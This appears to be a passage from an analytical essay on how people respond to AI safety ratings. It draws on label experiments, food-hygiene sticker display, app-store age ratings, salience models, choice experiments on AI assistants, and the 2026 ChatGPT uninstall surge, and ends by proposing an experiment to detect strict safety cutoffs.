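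### Paying for a label that is always right

People may be willing to pay to remove this kind of doubt. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) ran an online experiment with 610 participants, who earned coins worth two cents each. Participants chose between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and an AI-personalised one worth 35. To get the personalised basket, they had to share personal data, which might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm and cost them 30 coins later. Some knew the chance of a leak was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%.

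When people knew the chance of a leak, about half used the AI, as did about half of a comparison group that faced an equally costly random surcharge instead. When the chance was unclear, 56% of the comparison group used it, compared with 42% of those who shared answers about their preferences and 34% of those who shared their gender, age and income range. Even with a 50% chance of a leak, the AI basket would have been worth 20 coins on average, as much as the standard one. Many people therefore avoided an unclear risk to their data even though the AI basket was worth at least as much on average.

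This seems to conflict with Pfeuffer's finding that people assume a middling level when they lack information. But these participants knew a leak was possible, whereas Pfeuffer's received no warning about the unlabelled products. A vague warning about an AI product may put off more users than a missing rating.

Participants then bid for a label that, in a second round, would identify a secure AI system and remove the risk. The label was worth at most 15 coins, because anyone who paid more would earn less than with the standard basket. The average bid was 17.7 coins among people who had used the AI and 13.6 among those who had not. Erlei and colleagues conclude that demand for such labels is strong.

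The bids are weaker evidence of demand for privacy labels than this suggests. The averages include the comparison group, which bid to avoid the surcharge, and bids did not differ meaningfully between the groups. People may therefore have been paying for certainty in general. Bids could also range from 0 to 30 coins, so participants who were unsure what to bid may have settled near the midpoint of 15.

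Participants whose data had leaked raised their bids by about three or four coins, while those who had lost the surcharge lottery barely changed theirs. Outside the experiment, users may never learn that their data leaked or that a chatbot mishandled a crisis, so such harm may do little to increase demand for ratings. AI raters also can't offer a label that is always right, so people would probably pay less for real ratings than participants bid.

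### Three responses to doubt

A user who doubts a rating can ignore it, discount it, or believe it only when it is bad. Ignoring it removes safety from the decision unless the user has another source of information about safety. Ignoring the rating makes sense if it is no better than chance, but even the lenient test provides some information, especially about products that fail it.

Discounting means keeping the rating but giving differences in it less weight. In the earlier example, chatbot B scores 62 for safety and 95 for ability, while C scores 55 and 99. A parent who weighs the two attributes equally chooses B. If the parent thinks the safety scores are only half reliable and halves the gap between them, B's safety lead shrinks from 7 points to 3.5. C's 4-point lead in ability is now larger, so the parent switches to C. Doubts about a rating can therefore lead people to choose the product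 with the lower safety rating, even if they care about safety as much as before.

Someone who trusts ratings only when they are bad can still keep a firm cutoff at the bottom of the scale, rejecting a chatbot rated "Unacceptable" but giving no extra credit for "Low" over "Moderate". This is reasonable if the rater may be too lenient, but not if the rater may be too harsh. The label experiments did not measure how many people respond in each of these ways. Pfeuffer's participants had little reason to doubt the labels. The modest gains that Scharowski and colleagues found could have come from people discounting the label, or from some ignoring it and others trusting it fully.

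If many users believe only bad ratings and assume that unrated products are average, a developer has little to gain and a lot to lose by volunteering for a rating. Raters can limit this problem by testing products without the developer's cooperation. The Youth AI Safety Institute, for example, completes its assessments whether or not the company responds.

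## What happens when a rating is hard to notice or compare

Raters can test a product without its developer's cooperation, but they cannot make the developer show users the rating. Before a parent can refuse a chatbot because it is rated an "Unacceptable Risk", they have to come across the rating, notice it and understand it. If half of the parents who reach each step complete it, the rating can lead at most one in eight parents to refuse the product, however strict they are. A parent who wants to rank chatbots by safety also has to find ratings for the other chatbots.

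### Ratings that businesses can leave off the door

The UK's hygiene scheme makes it possible to compare compulsory and voluntary display. Food businesses in Wales and Northern Ireland must show their rating at the entrance or somewhere equally prominent, while those in England can choose whether to display it. In late 2025 the Food Standards Agency had mystery shoppers check 1,336 businesses.

| | England | Northern Ireland | Wales |
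|---|---|---|---|
| Display compulsory | No | Since 2016 | Since 2013 |
| Businesses showing a sticker | 70% | 92% | 95% |
| Businesses rated 0 to 2 showing a sticker | 1 of 20 | 4 of 6 | 16 of 19 |

In England, businesses with better ratings were much more likely to show them. The shoppers saw stickers at 81% of places rated 5, 51% of those rated 4 and 29% of those rated 3. In the other two countries, display varied little with the rating.

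Because the main audit included few low-rated businesses, the agency separately checked 413 in England with ratings of 0 to 2. Only 71 had a sticker, and only one of those stickers showed a valid rating. Most of the other stickers seemed to be left over from an earlier inspection. A diner in England who rejects any business rated below 3 but relies on stickers would therefore almost never see a rating low enough to rule one out.

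The diner could instead refuse every place without a sticker, but this would rule out many good ones. About 30% of English businesses show no sticker, while only 3% are rated 0 to 2. Even if none of those low-rated businesses showed a sticker, about nine in ten places without one would be rated 3 or better.

Requiring businesses to display their rating at the door has done little to help people who choose online. Among businesses with a website, 9% in England and 8% in Wales showed their rating on it. A law requiring AI developers to show a rating on their own websites might similarly do little to help people who download a chatbot from an app store.

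### What people see when they choose an AI product

The closest thing to a safety rating on an App Store product page is an age rating. Apple's *Design safe and age‑appropriate experiences for your apps and games* says the company generates this rating from developers' answers about sensitive content and certain features. Apple also tells developers to account for AI assistants and chatbots in their answers, according to App Developer Magazine's *Apple age rating update*. But the rating is a recommended minimum age based on what an app contains, so a parent can't learn from it how often a chatbot mishandles a crisis.

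Age ratings for AI companion apps can also be inconsistent. PPC Land reports on an analysis that found the same product rated as suitable for 13-year-olds in one store and for adults only in another. In Apple's store, the best-known companion apps, such as Character.AI and Replika, were rated 17+, while more than a thousand others, many with names that suggested romance, were rated 4+. In July 2026 Senator Ossoff's office (2026) published a letter asking Apple how many reports of inaccurate age ratings it had received in the past year and how it checks that the ratings work.

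People who compare models rather than apps may see no safety rating at first. Artificial Analysis' page on a model released in November 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, opens with a summary of the model's intelligence, performance, cost and verbosity. Anthropic's launch page, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), gives the price in the introduction and covers safety in its own section further down.

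Software developers can find safety results more easily. Microsoft's model catalogue for developers shows the top three models for quality, safety, cost and performance. The safety ranking uses the attack success rate, or how often attempts to get harmful answers out of a model succeed. A parent choosing an app for a teenager would have no reason to look in the catalogue.

### System cards that few people may read

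System cards are public, but a user has to find the relevant result among many others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, which would take about seven hours to read at two minutes a page. The card for the earlier Claude Fable 5 had 319. The 2026 card opens with a four-page summary, which puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low". The results on suicide and self-harm begin on page 66.

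There seem to be no public figures on how many people read system cards. The nearest evidence concerns model cards, which are usually much shorter descriptions. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate how to improve model card integration with existing user flows* (2023), a task on the software tracker used by Wikipedia's developers, mentions that their model cards "might be generally receiving very little traffic" but gives no numbers. The developer who edited the task first asked in its title why the cards got so little traffic, then changed the title to ask whether they did.

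A 2022 experiment tested whether more detailed model cards increase downloads. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, chose 42 popular models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Each had no card or one of at most 100 words. An employee of the site wrote detailed cards averaging about 600 words, and the researchers added them in two batches a week apart. They compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone.

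In the second batch, downloads of the 16 models rose by 29%, with a margin of error from 11% to 48%. In the first batch, downloads of the 26 models rose by 2.2%, almost the same as the 2.4% rise in the comparison group. The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, so the holiday does not explain the difference between the batches well.

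Even the larger rise is weak evidence about how safety information affects downloads. A detailed card describes what a model does and how to run it, and either description could attract downloads. No card in the experiment carried a safety grade, and the researchers did not test whether describing a model's risks deters people from downloading it.

Many model cards contain no safety information that a user could check against a minimum. Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 cards and found that 17.4% had a section on the model's limitations. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found a safety risk assessment for fewer than 10% of about 98,000 models on the same site. Cards that do cover safety are hard to compare because developers choose different topics and cover them in different depth, as *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found in a sample of 100.

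### Why a price gap can draw more attention than a safety gap

Users who have seen a safety rating may still pay more attention to the price. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013), in *Salience and Consumer Choice*, propose that an attribute is salient when a product's level of it is far from the average of the available options, in proportion to the size of the numbers. One formula they use is

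salience = |a − ā| / (a + ā)

Here a is the product's level and ā is the average. Suppose a parent is choosing between a free chatbot that scores 60 for safety and a $20 chatbot that scores 80. The average price is then $10 and the average safety score is 70.

| | Free chatbot | $20 chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Salience of price | 10 / 10 = 1 | 10 / 30 = 0.33 |
| Salience of safety | 10 / 130 = 0.077 | 10 / 150 = 0.067 |

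Price is more salient than safety for both chatbots, by a factor of 13 for the free one and 5 for the other. In the model, buyers therefore give price more weight and safety less than they otherwise would. This distortion grows as δ, a number between 0 and 1, gets smaller. When price is salient, buyers need 1/δ dollars' worth of extra quality to make up for each extra dollar of price.

If the parent values each point of safety at $1.50, the second chatbot's 20-point lead is worth $30. The chatbot costs $20, so a parent with no distortion (δ = 1) buys it. If δ is 0.5, the lead would have to be worth $40 to justify the price, so the parent takes the free chatbot.

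The parent still weighs safety against price, however. If the $20 chatbot scored 90, its lead would be worth $45 and the parent would buy it, even though price would still be more salient. As δ approaches 0, the parent considers only price and so picks the cheapest chatbot, rather than rejecting every chatbot above some price limit. Salience in this model therefore distorts the weights without creating a cutoff. The model also assumes that buyers know the price and quality of every option, so it does not explain why some people never see a rating.

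The same price gap stands out less when both products are expensive. In an example from Bordalo and colleagues, the price difference between two wines is salient when they cost $10 and $20 in a shop, but the quality difference is salient when they cost $50 and $60 in a restaurant. For the two chatbots, price and safety would be equally salient at prices of $60 and $80, and safety would stand out more than price if both prices rose by the same amount. If both chatbots cost the same, price has a salience of 0. A safety rating should therefore get more attention when people compare free assistants, or subscriptions at the same price, than when they choose between a free assistant and a paid one.

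The formula also implies that the salience of safety depends on how a rater expresses the result. If two chatbots respond safely 98% and 99% of the time, the salience of safety is about 0.003 for both. If the rater instead reports that they fail 2% and 1% of the time, it rises to 0.14 for the first and 0.20 for the second. Bordalo and colleagues did not test this, but the formula suggests that failure rates would draw more attention than success rates.

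### Scores that mean little on their own

People often see one product at a time, and they may then learn nothing from a score they notice. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked students how much they would pay for a product or what salary they would offer a job candidate. Some students judged two options side by side, while others judged only one. In each of four experiments, one option was better on an attribute that is hard to judge without a comparison, and the other was better on an attribute that is easy to judge alone.

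| Options | Students | Valued more side by side | Valued more when seen alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-hand music dictionaries | 116 | 20,000 entries and a torn cover | 10,000 entries and no damage |
| Job candidates | 112 | 70 programs written in a particular language | Better university grades |
| Televisions | 98 | Higher score for picture clarity | Longer warranty |
| CD players | 202 | Less sound distortion | Room for more CDs |

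Few students knew whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but every student knew that a torn cover is bad. Some of the price differences were small enough to be due to chance, but the reversal between the two ways of judging was statistically significant in all four experiments.

To make distortion easier to judge, Hsee told some students in the CD player experiment that it ranged from 0.002% for the best players to 0.012% for the worst. These students valued the player with less distortion more highly even when they saw only one player. For a chatbot with a safety score of 62, the equivalent would be to print the best and worst chatbots' scores beside its own.

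However, the range shows only how a product compares with its rivals, as do most of AILuminate's grades. Without a range, a score on a single chatbot's page would probably have little effect until the parent compared it with other scores, but the parent could judge a label such as "Unacceptable Risk" on its own.

Hsee's results support this only indirectly. The students did not buy anything, and none of the attributes concerned safety. The effect is well established, since Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein later found similar reversals in many studies. There seem to be no experiments that show people the same AI safety result as a letter, a colour and a number, so it is unclear which format leads the most people to exclude a product.

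Comparing products side by side does not always lead to better choices than judging each one on its own. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, asks whether either method is reliable. A parent comparing safety scores of 91 and 93 might pay extra for a difference too small to matter in use.

### Filters that eliminate products for the user

A filter can apply a cutoff without the user having to read any ratings. Microsoft's catalogue charts models' quality against their safety. Developers can use the chart to find the best model that, in Microsoft's words, "still meets a defined safety threshold", or the safest model at a given level of quality.

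Using a safety rating as a minimum can lead to a different choice from using it to rank options. Among the four chatbots in the earlier example, a user who requires a safety score of at least 60 and then picks the most able chatbot gets B, while a user who requires an ability score of at least 70 and then picks the safest gets A.

A filter can also make people choose more strictly than they intend. Someone with a soft cutoff of 60 might accept a safety score of 59 in return for a much more capable model, but a filter set at 60 removes that model before they see it. Choices on a site with this filter would look like strict elimination, even if many users would have accepted a slightly lower score for a more capable model.

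A parental control that blocks apps above a chosen age rating works the same way. The parent sets it once and never has to check a rating again, but the control depends entirely on the ratings being right. If a parent allows only apps rated 4+, a romantic companion app with that rating gets through. A filter's designer also has to decide whether to hide unrated products, which affects how much developers gain by getting a rating.

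### How a strict minority can look like mild preferences

When only some users see a rating, it can be hard to tell from sales figures that some of them apply a strict cutoff. Suppose two chatbots, P and Q, each have half the market, and a rater gives P its worst grade. Only 40% of users see the grade. Half of them refuse to use P, and the other half ignore the grade. The 20% of users who refuse P all choose Q, while the remaining 80% still split evenly, so P's share falls from 50% to 40%.

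An analyst who assumes everyone saw the grade would conclude that users give safety a modest weight. In a logit model, P's fall from 50% to 40% means the bad grade lowered its score by 0.41. Suppose each dollar off P's yearly price raises its score by 0.05. The table compares this model's predictions with what would happen.

| Situation | P's share if everyone weighs the grade | P's actual share |
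|---|---|---|
| After the grade | 40% | 40% |
| P costs $8 less | 50% | 48% |
| P costs $40 less | 83% | 70% |
| An app store shows everyone the grade | 40% | 25% |

The analyst's model is nearly accurate for a small discount, so P's developer could use it for years without noticing a problem. It overestimates how many customers a large discount would attract, because the 20% who refuse P won't choose it at any price. Its largest error is for the app store, where it predicts no change because it assumes that everyone has already seen the grade. P actually loses more than a third of its remaining customers.

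The last figure assumes that users who had not seen the grade are as strict as those who had, but people who look for ratings probably care more about them. In the UK, for example, people who live with children are more likely than others to check hygiene ratings. If users who had not seen the grade are less strict, P's share would fall by less than the table shows.

Choice experiments have the reverse problem because they show the rating to every participant. In an experiment on these two chatbots, half the participants would refuse P and its estimated share would be 25%, although only 20% of real users refuse it at first. To predict sales, researchers would also have to measure how many users see the rating when they choose. An app store could measure both how many users see the rating and how many refuse P by showing the rating to a random half of its visitors and recording who opens it.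 If some of those who open the rating still don't choose P after a large price cut, that would be much better evidence of a cutoff than a fall in total sales.

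## What is known about choices among AI products

No app store seems to have published a test like that, so the direct evidence on AI products comes from choice experiments, surveys and estimates of app use. In the experiments, people chose between different data policies, medical device labels or ethical promises. No published experiment seems to have included both a safety rating and the option of choosing nothing. Without both, researchers cannot tell whether a poor rating makes people refuse an AI product or only like it less.

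### What users would pay for privacy

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 US adults who use AI assistants. Zou works for the company Profound. Each participant made six choices between two invented subscription plans, and could also choose neither. The plans differed in monthly price and in three data policies: whether people reviewed conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

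| Feature | Monthly value | Share of choices in which it was the main reason |
|---|---|---|
| No human review | $11.20 | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | 16% |
| Price | – | 38% |

Zou estimated these values with a logit model, dividing the weight of each feature by the weight of a dollar. The first figure means that, on average, a plan with human review would have to cost $11.20 less to be as attractive as one without it. In this model, every user has some discount that would make up for human review. Users who would never accept human review raise the average, but the feature is still given a price.

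The option of choosing neither plan could have revealed users with a strict minimum for privacy, who would choose neither if both plans involved human review. Assuming that each plan had an even chance of human review, both had it in a quarter of the choices, or one or two of each person's six. But Zou left the "neither" answers out of the estimates, so that the values would describe people who would choose some plan. That is reasonable for a study of prices, but it removes the choices in which a strict minimum would show. The original answers could still provide good evidence of a cutoff on privacy if the same people repeatedly chose neither plan when both had human review, and accepted plans without it.

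The value people placed on avoiding human review rose from $9.45 a month for non-sensitive tasks to $15.24 for highly sensitive ones. The increase may reflect everyone caring somewhat more when the task was sensitive, or a few more people refusing human review outright. The attributes did not include a safety rating, so even a full analysis of the "neither" answers would not show how people use ratings.

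The survey also helps explain why a minimum may have no effect. More than 80% of users were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but about 60% did not know whether their assistant's developer trained on those conversations. Zou counted how many of five protective steps, such as deleting their history, each person had taken. People who knew the training policy had taken 0.34 more steps than otherwise similar people who did not, while each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with 0.17 more steps.

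Zou concludes that knowledge matters more than concern, but this depends on the comparison. The least and most concerned users differ by four points, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.67 steps, twice the difference associated with knowing the policy. But most users are already concerned, so knowledge may explain better than concern why some act and others don't.

### Labels for medical AI

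An official approval is like a safety rating with two levels. Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, asked 340 US patients to imagine a smartwatch and phone app that uses AI to detect an irregular heartbeat. The patients saw 16 pairs of labels for such devices. For each pair, they said which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use. The table shows how many percentage points each piece of information added to the probability that patients would pick a device.

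| Information on the label | Trust | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval, compared with no mention | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| High accuracy, compared with low | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| A health professional checks the results, compared with no mention | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Benefit over usual care, compared with no mention | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Patients opt in to data sharing, compared with opting out | 9.0 | 10.9 |
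| Expert endorsement, compared with no mention | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| Proactive safety checks, compared with reactive ones | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Approval had the largest effect on trust but only the fourth largest on use, so a good safety rating might also improve people's opinion of a product more than it changes what they choose. The two effects of safety checks were too small to distinguish from zero. Both versions described a way of managing errors and neither described an unsafe device, so this result doesn't mean that patients ignore danger.

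Patients had to pick one device from every pair, so when neither label mentioned approval, the data would not show that someone who refuses any unapproved device would have refused both. Each item also had only two levels, so the experiment could not have found a point on a scale where acceptance suddenly falls.

A second experiment with the same patients gives a rough upper limit on how many would refuse a device whose label did not mention approval. Each patient saw four labels one at a time and said how likely they would be to use the device. About 72% of the answers were "likely" or "very likely", and 11% were "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Half of the label designs did not mention approval, so even if all the negative answers were about those designs, at most about 22% of the answers about them were negative. Most patients were therefore willing to consider such a device, although they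 might have reacted differently to a label stating that a regulator had rejected it.

Other research on medical AI rarely includes safety. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, reviewed 28 choice experiments with patients, clinicians and the public. They classed only one of the 163 attributes as safety, the comparison of safety checks in the smartwatch study, where it mattered least. How well the AI worked was the most important attribute in 17 of 30 applications. Nearly all the experiments used logit models or similar methods, and the review lists none with a separate screening stage.

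### A strict minority inside an average

Average effects like these, like sales figures, can obscure a minority who always choose the approved product. Suppose people see eight pairs of devices, identical except that only one in each pair is approved, and choose the approved device 69% of the time. Everyone might favour approval slightly and choose the approved device with a probability of 69% each time. Or 38% of people might always choose it while the other 62% ignore approval and choose at random, which gives the same average (0.38 + 0.62 × 0.5 = 0.69).

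Researchers could separate these explanations by looking at each person's answers. About 5% of people would choose the approved device all eight times if preferences were mild (0.69⁸), compared with about 38% if a minority were strict. But some of that minority might follow a lexicographic rule and still accept an unapproved device if it were the only kind available. To find out, researchers would have to offer a choice in which neither device has approval and the patient can decline both.

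*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Participants imagined using AI for medical treatment, a bank loan or education, and chose 11 times between two systems, each displaying four of 11 ethical principles, such as protecting privacy or avoiding harm. Avoiding harm had only the fifth-largest weight across the whole sample, but the study shows that such an average can hide large differences among participants.

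The researchers then used a latent class model, which sorts people into groups with similar weights.

| Group | Share of participants | Largest weight | Second-largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethically disengaged | 47% | Responsibility, 0.10 | Sustainability, 0.06 |
| Balanced moderates | 32% | Fairness, 0.59 | Transparency, 0.42 |
| Privacy-centric | 13% | Privacy, 1.57 | Trust, 0.53 |
| Safety conscious | 8% | Avoiding harm, 2.08 | Responsibility, 0.71 |

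For the safety-conscious group, avoiding harm comes close to a lexicographic priority. A system that displayed this principle and the three the group valued least would score 2.72, compared with 2.56 for a system that displayed the four it valued most after avoiding harm. So no combination of other principles in this experiment could outscore a system designed to avoid harm. But the scores in this extreme case are so close that the logit model predicts the group would choose the harm-avoiding system only 54% of the time.

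The experiment could show strong priorities like this one, but not whether participants would refuse a system outright, because they had to choose one of the two. Price and ability did not vary, and a large advantage in either might have changed the safety-conscious group's choices. All the principles were positive, such as a system "designed to be fair in operation", so participants never had to decide whether to accept a system known to be harmful.

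People who imagined medical treatment were more likely to be in the safety-conscious group, and those who imagined applying for a loan were less likely. This fits the earlier evidence that people refuse trade-offs more often when the possible harm is severe. These results suggest that a small minority of users may put safety far above everything else, while nearly half barely respond to it. However, the 8% is not an estimate of how many people would reject a chatbot with a poor rating.

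### Experiments on chatbots and AI assistants

Price may have less influence when people object to the purpose of an AI product. *Demand for Conversational AI*, by Ash, Capozza and Galletta, surveyed 1,989 people in the US about using AI for administrative tasks, studying, wellness, friendship and romance. Interest was highest in the practical uses and lowest in romance. Making the product free raised interest sharply, but less so for uses that resemble a relationship. The researchers attribute this to social drawbacks that a lower price cannot remove. This could mean that some people would refuse an AI companion at any price, or that most people would need more than a free subscription to overcome their reluctance.

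*Choosing the Future of Learning* reports a choice experiment in which 1,705 people chose between educational chatbots. The chatbots varied on nine attributes, including cost and speed, but safety was not one of them. The accuracy of answers and other people's opinions influenced choices most. For parents and schools, other people's opinions may matter as much as a safety rating. If a school discourages using a poorly rated chatbot, families may avoid it even if they have no minimum rating of their own.

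A larger experiment, registered by Lee and Yang (2025) as *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, could provide better evidence. They plan to show about 5,000 US adults ten sets of AI assistants each and measure how often participants choose "None". Half the participants will also see an assistant from a public institution, so the results should show which private assistants lose users when a new option appears. The registration lists the trial as "in development" and has no results, and no paper from it seems to have appeared. It mentions that provider, performance, access and price will vary, but does not mention a safety rating.

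| Study | Can people decline every option? | What varies in relation to safety | Could the design detect refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou | Yes, but the estimates leave these answers out | Privacy policies only | For privacy, if someone reanalysed the answers |
| Zhu and colleagues, pairs of labels | No | Approval and type of safety check | No |
| Carroll and colleagues | No | A promise to avoid harm | No, only a strong priority |
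| Lee and Yang | Yes | No safety rating mentioned | For other attributes |

### What users say about trust and refusal

People who doubt that chatbots are safe often use them anyway. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 123 people in the US about trust, fairness and risk in *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents*. They sorted respondents into three groups. The "Hesitant Skeptics", 30% of the sample, had the least trust and saw the most risk of discriminatory or false answers. Yet 41% of them used chatbots frequently, compared with about two-thirds of the "Confident Adopters", who saw the least risk.

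These results suggest that low trust reduces chatbot use but does not stop everyone. However, respondents were not asked to choose between products or to consider a published rating. Cause and effect may also run the other way, with frequent users coming to trust chatbots through good experiences.

Trust may matter more for whether people are willing to pay for an AI service than for how much they would pay. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay monthly for an AI service. Among those willing to pay, trust did not significantly predict the amount. This would fit people first excluding services they distrust, then valuing the rest for other reasons. But the survey measured trust in AI in general, so it cannot show that people exclude particular products after reading about their safety.

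Some people state minimums for AI features directly. EMARKETER's *AI assistants face consumer skepticism, value concerns* reports a survey in which 31% of US adults said they would drop a product if they could not turn off its AI assistant. Some of them would probably keep a product they liked, as with the "completely unacceptable" features in older surveys. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues found a large gap between concern and behaviour among 300 US ChatGPT users.

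People may also want the law to set a minimum safety standard that they would not apply to their own choices. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in seven countries in which participants compared proposals for regulating AI and generally preferred those that put safety ahead of innovation. These preferences are weak evidence about which products people will use, because an individual gives up very little by supporting such a rule but loses a chatbot's benefits by refusing to use it.

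### Continued use and sudden departures

Many adults use products that the Youth AI Safety Institute rates "Unacceptable" for young people. In Zou's June 2026 survey, 20% of AI users had used Grok in the past month, and 21% had used Meta AI. Few people made either their main assistant (1.8% for Grok and 0.6% for Meta AI). Lack of awareness of alternatives does not easily explain this use, since participants knew about six of the eight assistants in the survey on average, and four in five had tried more than one.

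These figures do not show that users disregarded the ratings. Zou did not ask whether people had seen them, and adults can reasonably think that a rating for teenagers does not apply to them. The survey also did not compare use before and after a rating appeared. There seems to be no public data on this for any AI product, including ChatGPT after the Institute assessed its teen version.

The best-documented case of users leaving an AI product is their departure from ChatGPT after OpenAI announced a deal with the US Department of Defense in late February 2026. Hours earlier, Anthropic had lost its contract with the department after refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. The department had agreed to similar limits in its deal with OpenAI, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). An Instagram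 account called "quitGPT" gained about 10,000 followers.

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates by the market research firm Sensor Tower of users' response to the deal. The comparisons below are for the ChatGPT app in the United States.

| Measure | Comparison | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One-star reviews | Saturday 28 February with the day before | +775% |
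| Uninstalls | Saturday 28 February with the day before | +295% |
| New downloads | Saturday 28 February with the day before | −13% |
| Daily users | Saturday 28 February with the day before | −13% |
| Daily users | With the previous week | −2% |

The rise in uninstalls looks much larger than the fall in use because few people delete an app on a normal day. Some of the 13% fall in daily users may reflect lower weekend use, so the comparison with the previous week is probably a better measure of how many people had stopped using the app by then.

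Claude gained far more, relative to its size. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the US that weekend. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large as Claude's, so if 1% of ChatGPT's users switched to Claude, Claude's audience would grow by about 60%. A download ranking can therefore change substantially even if almost all users stay with the product they already use.

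Later figures suggest the reaction continued but weakened. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) reports that uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier, and 132% higher in April. Some of this increase probably happened because more people had the app. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that consumer growth spread across age groups in the first quarter, which included the first month of the boycott. There seem to be no comparable figures on people leaving Grok.

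The people who deleted ChatGPT excluded a product because of its developer's conduct, much as participants in the studies of protected values said they would refuse to take part in something wrong. Their response is little evidence of how users react to ratings, because no safety rating had changed. The news was also very prominent, and users had an obvious alternative. A grade on a rater's website has neither advantage, so users could easily react less to a bad rating.

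Some users campaigned to keep GPT-4o even though OpenAI, its developer, considered the replacement safer. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. It had reported that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the campaign. For some users, the qualities they liked in GPT-4o may have outweighed the safety concern, as a compensatory rule would allow. Others may not have known about OpenAI's finding or may have disagreed with it. The campaigners do not represent users in general.

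### When a school or employer chooses first

Schools and employers often decide which AI products people can use before those people compare them. If a school approves two of six chatbots, its pupils will never choose the other four on school devices, even if they weigh price, ability and safety against each other. Their choices can then look as if they had strictly eliminated those four themselves, as can also happen with a website's filter, so researchers need to know which products were available to each person.

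An approval committee does not have to use a strict cutoff either. It might refuse every chatbot rated "High" or worse, or it might accept a poor rating because the price is low. In both cases, its decision excludes products for everyone it covers, so one committee that uses a rating as a minimum can affect more users than hundreds of strict parents.

Zou's survey suggests that organisations play a large part in the use of some products. Among Microsoft Copilot users, 20% have a plan from an employer or school and 8% pay for their own. For ChatGPT, the shares are 7% and 25%. A poor rating would probably affect the use of Copilot mainly through purchasing departments, and the use of ChatGPT more through individual users' choices.

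No public data seem to show how many schools or employers use published safety ratings to decide which AI products to approve. The most prominent exclusion of 2026 had a different basis. The Trump administration ordered government agencies to stop using Claude during a dispute over military use (Newsday, 2026). Pham's *The Government's Block of Anthropic and the Future of AI Procurement* traces the decision to a conflict over whether technology companies can limit how a government uses their products. The same dispute led consumers to download Claude in record numbers that week.

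Institutional lists also have limits, because a pupil can open a blocked chatbot on a personal phone and an employee can use a private account. If many do, a ban will reduce use on official devices more than overall use, so a study of approved lists would have to measure both.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A better experiment would repeatedly ask people to choose one of several AI assistants or none. Each would have one of five safety ratings, from "Minimal Risk" to "Unacceptable Risk". Price and ability would vary widely and independently of the rating, so some poorly rated assistants would be free and far more capable than better-rated ones. Some participants would choose for themselves, and others for a teenager in their care.

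The table shows how people who want an assistant, and who follow different rules, should respond to one rated "Unacceptable".

| Situation | Weighs all attributes | Soft cutoff | Lexicographic, safety first | Firm cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is slightly cheaper and more able than a safer rival | May choose it | Chooses the rival | Chooses the rival | Chooses the rival |
| It is free and vastly more able | Chooses it | Chooses it | Chooses the rival | Chooses the rival |
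| Every assistant has this rating | Chooses the best overall | Chooses the best overall | Chooses by the next attribute | Chooses none |

Wide ranges of price and ability distinguish the first two groups from the last two, and the "none" option distinguishes a lexicographic chooser from one with a firm cutoff. Having five ratings would also show whether people share a cutoff, which affects developers' incentives.

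To distinguish firm refusal from great reluctance, an experiment would need to offer each person enough excellent but poorly rated assistants. Someone who accepts such offers half the time has only a 1.6% chance of rejecting six in a row (0.5⁶), so six rejections would be fairly good evidence against that acceptance rate. But someone who accepts one in five has a 26% chance of rejecting six in a row, and it takes 14 offers to reduce that chance below 5%. A typical experiment with six choices per person therefore cannot reliably make the distinction.

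The researchers would also randomly vary whether participants are told that the developer, an independent laboratory or a government agency did the testing. Half the participants would see the rating beside the product's name, and the other half would have to open a link to see it. If fewer people refuse an assistant when its developer did the testing, doubt about the rating makes them apply their minimums less strictly. If fewer refuse it when the rating is behind a link, the researchers can check whether those who opened the link were as strict as those who saw the rating beside the name.

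Suppose 10% of people refuse the worst-rated assistant when the developer verified the rating, and 15% refuse it when a government agency did. The study would need about 680 people for each type of verifier, or just over 2,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. Testing whether visibility changes the effect of the verifier would take many more people.

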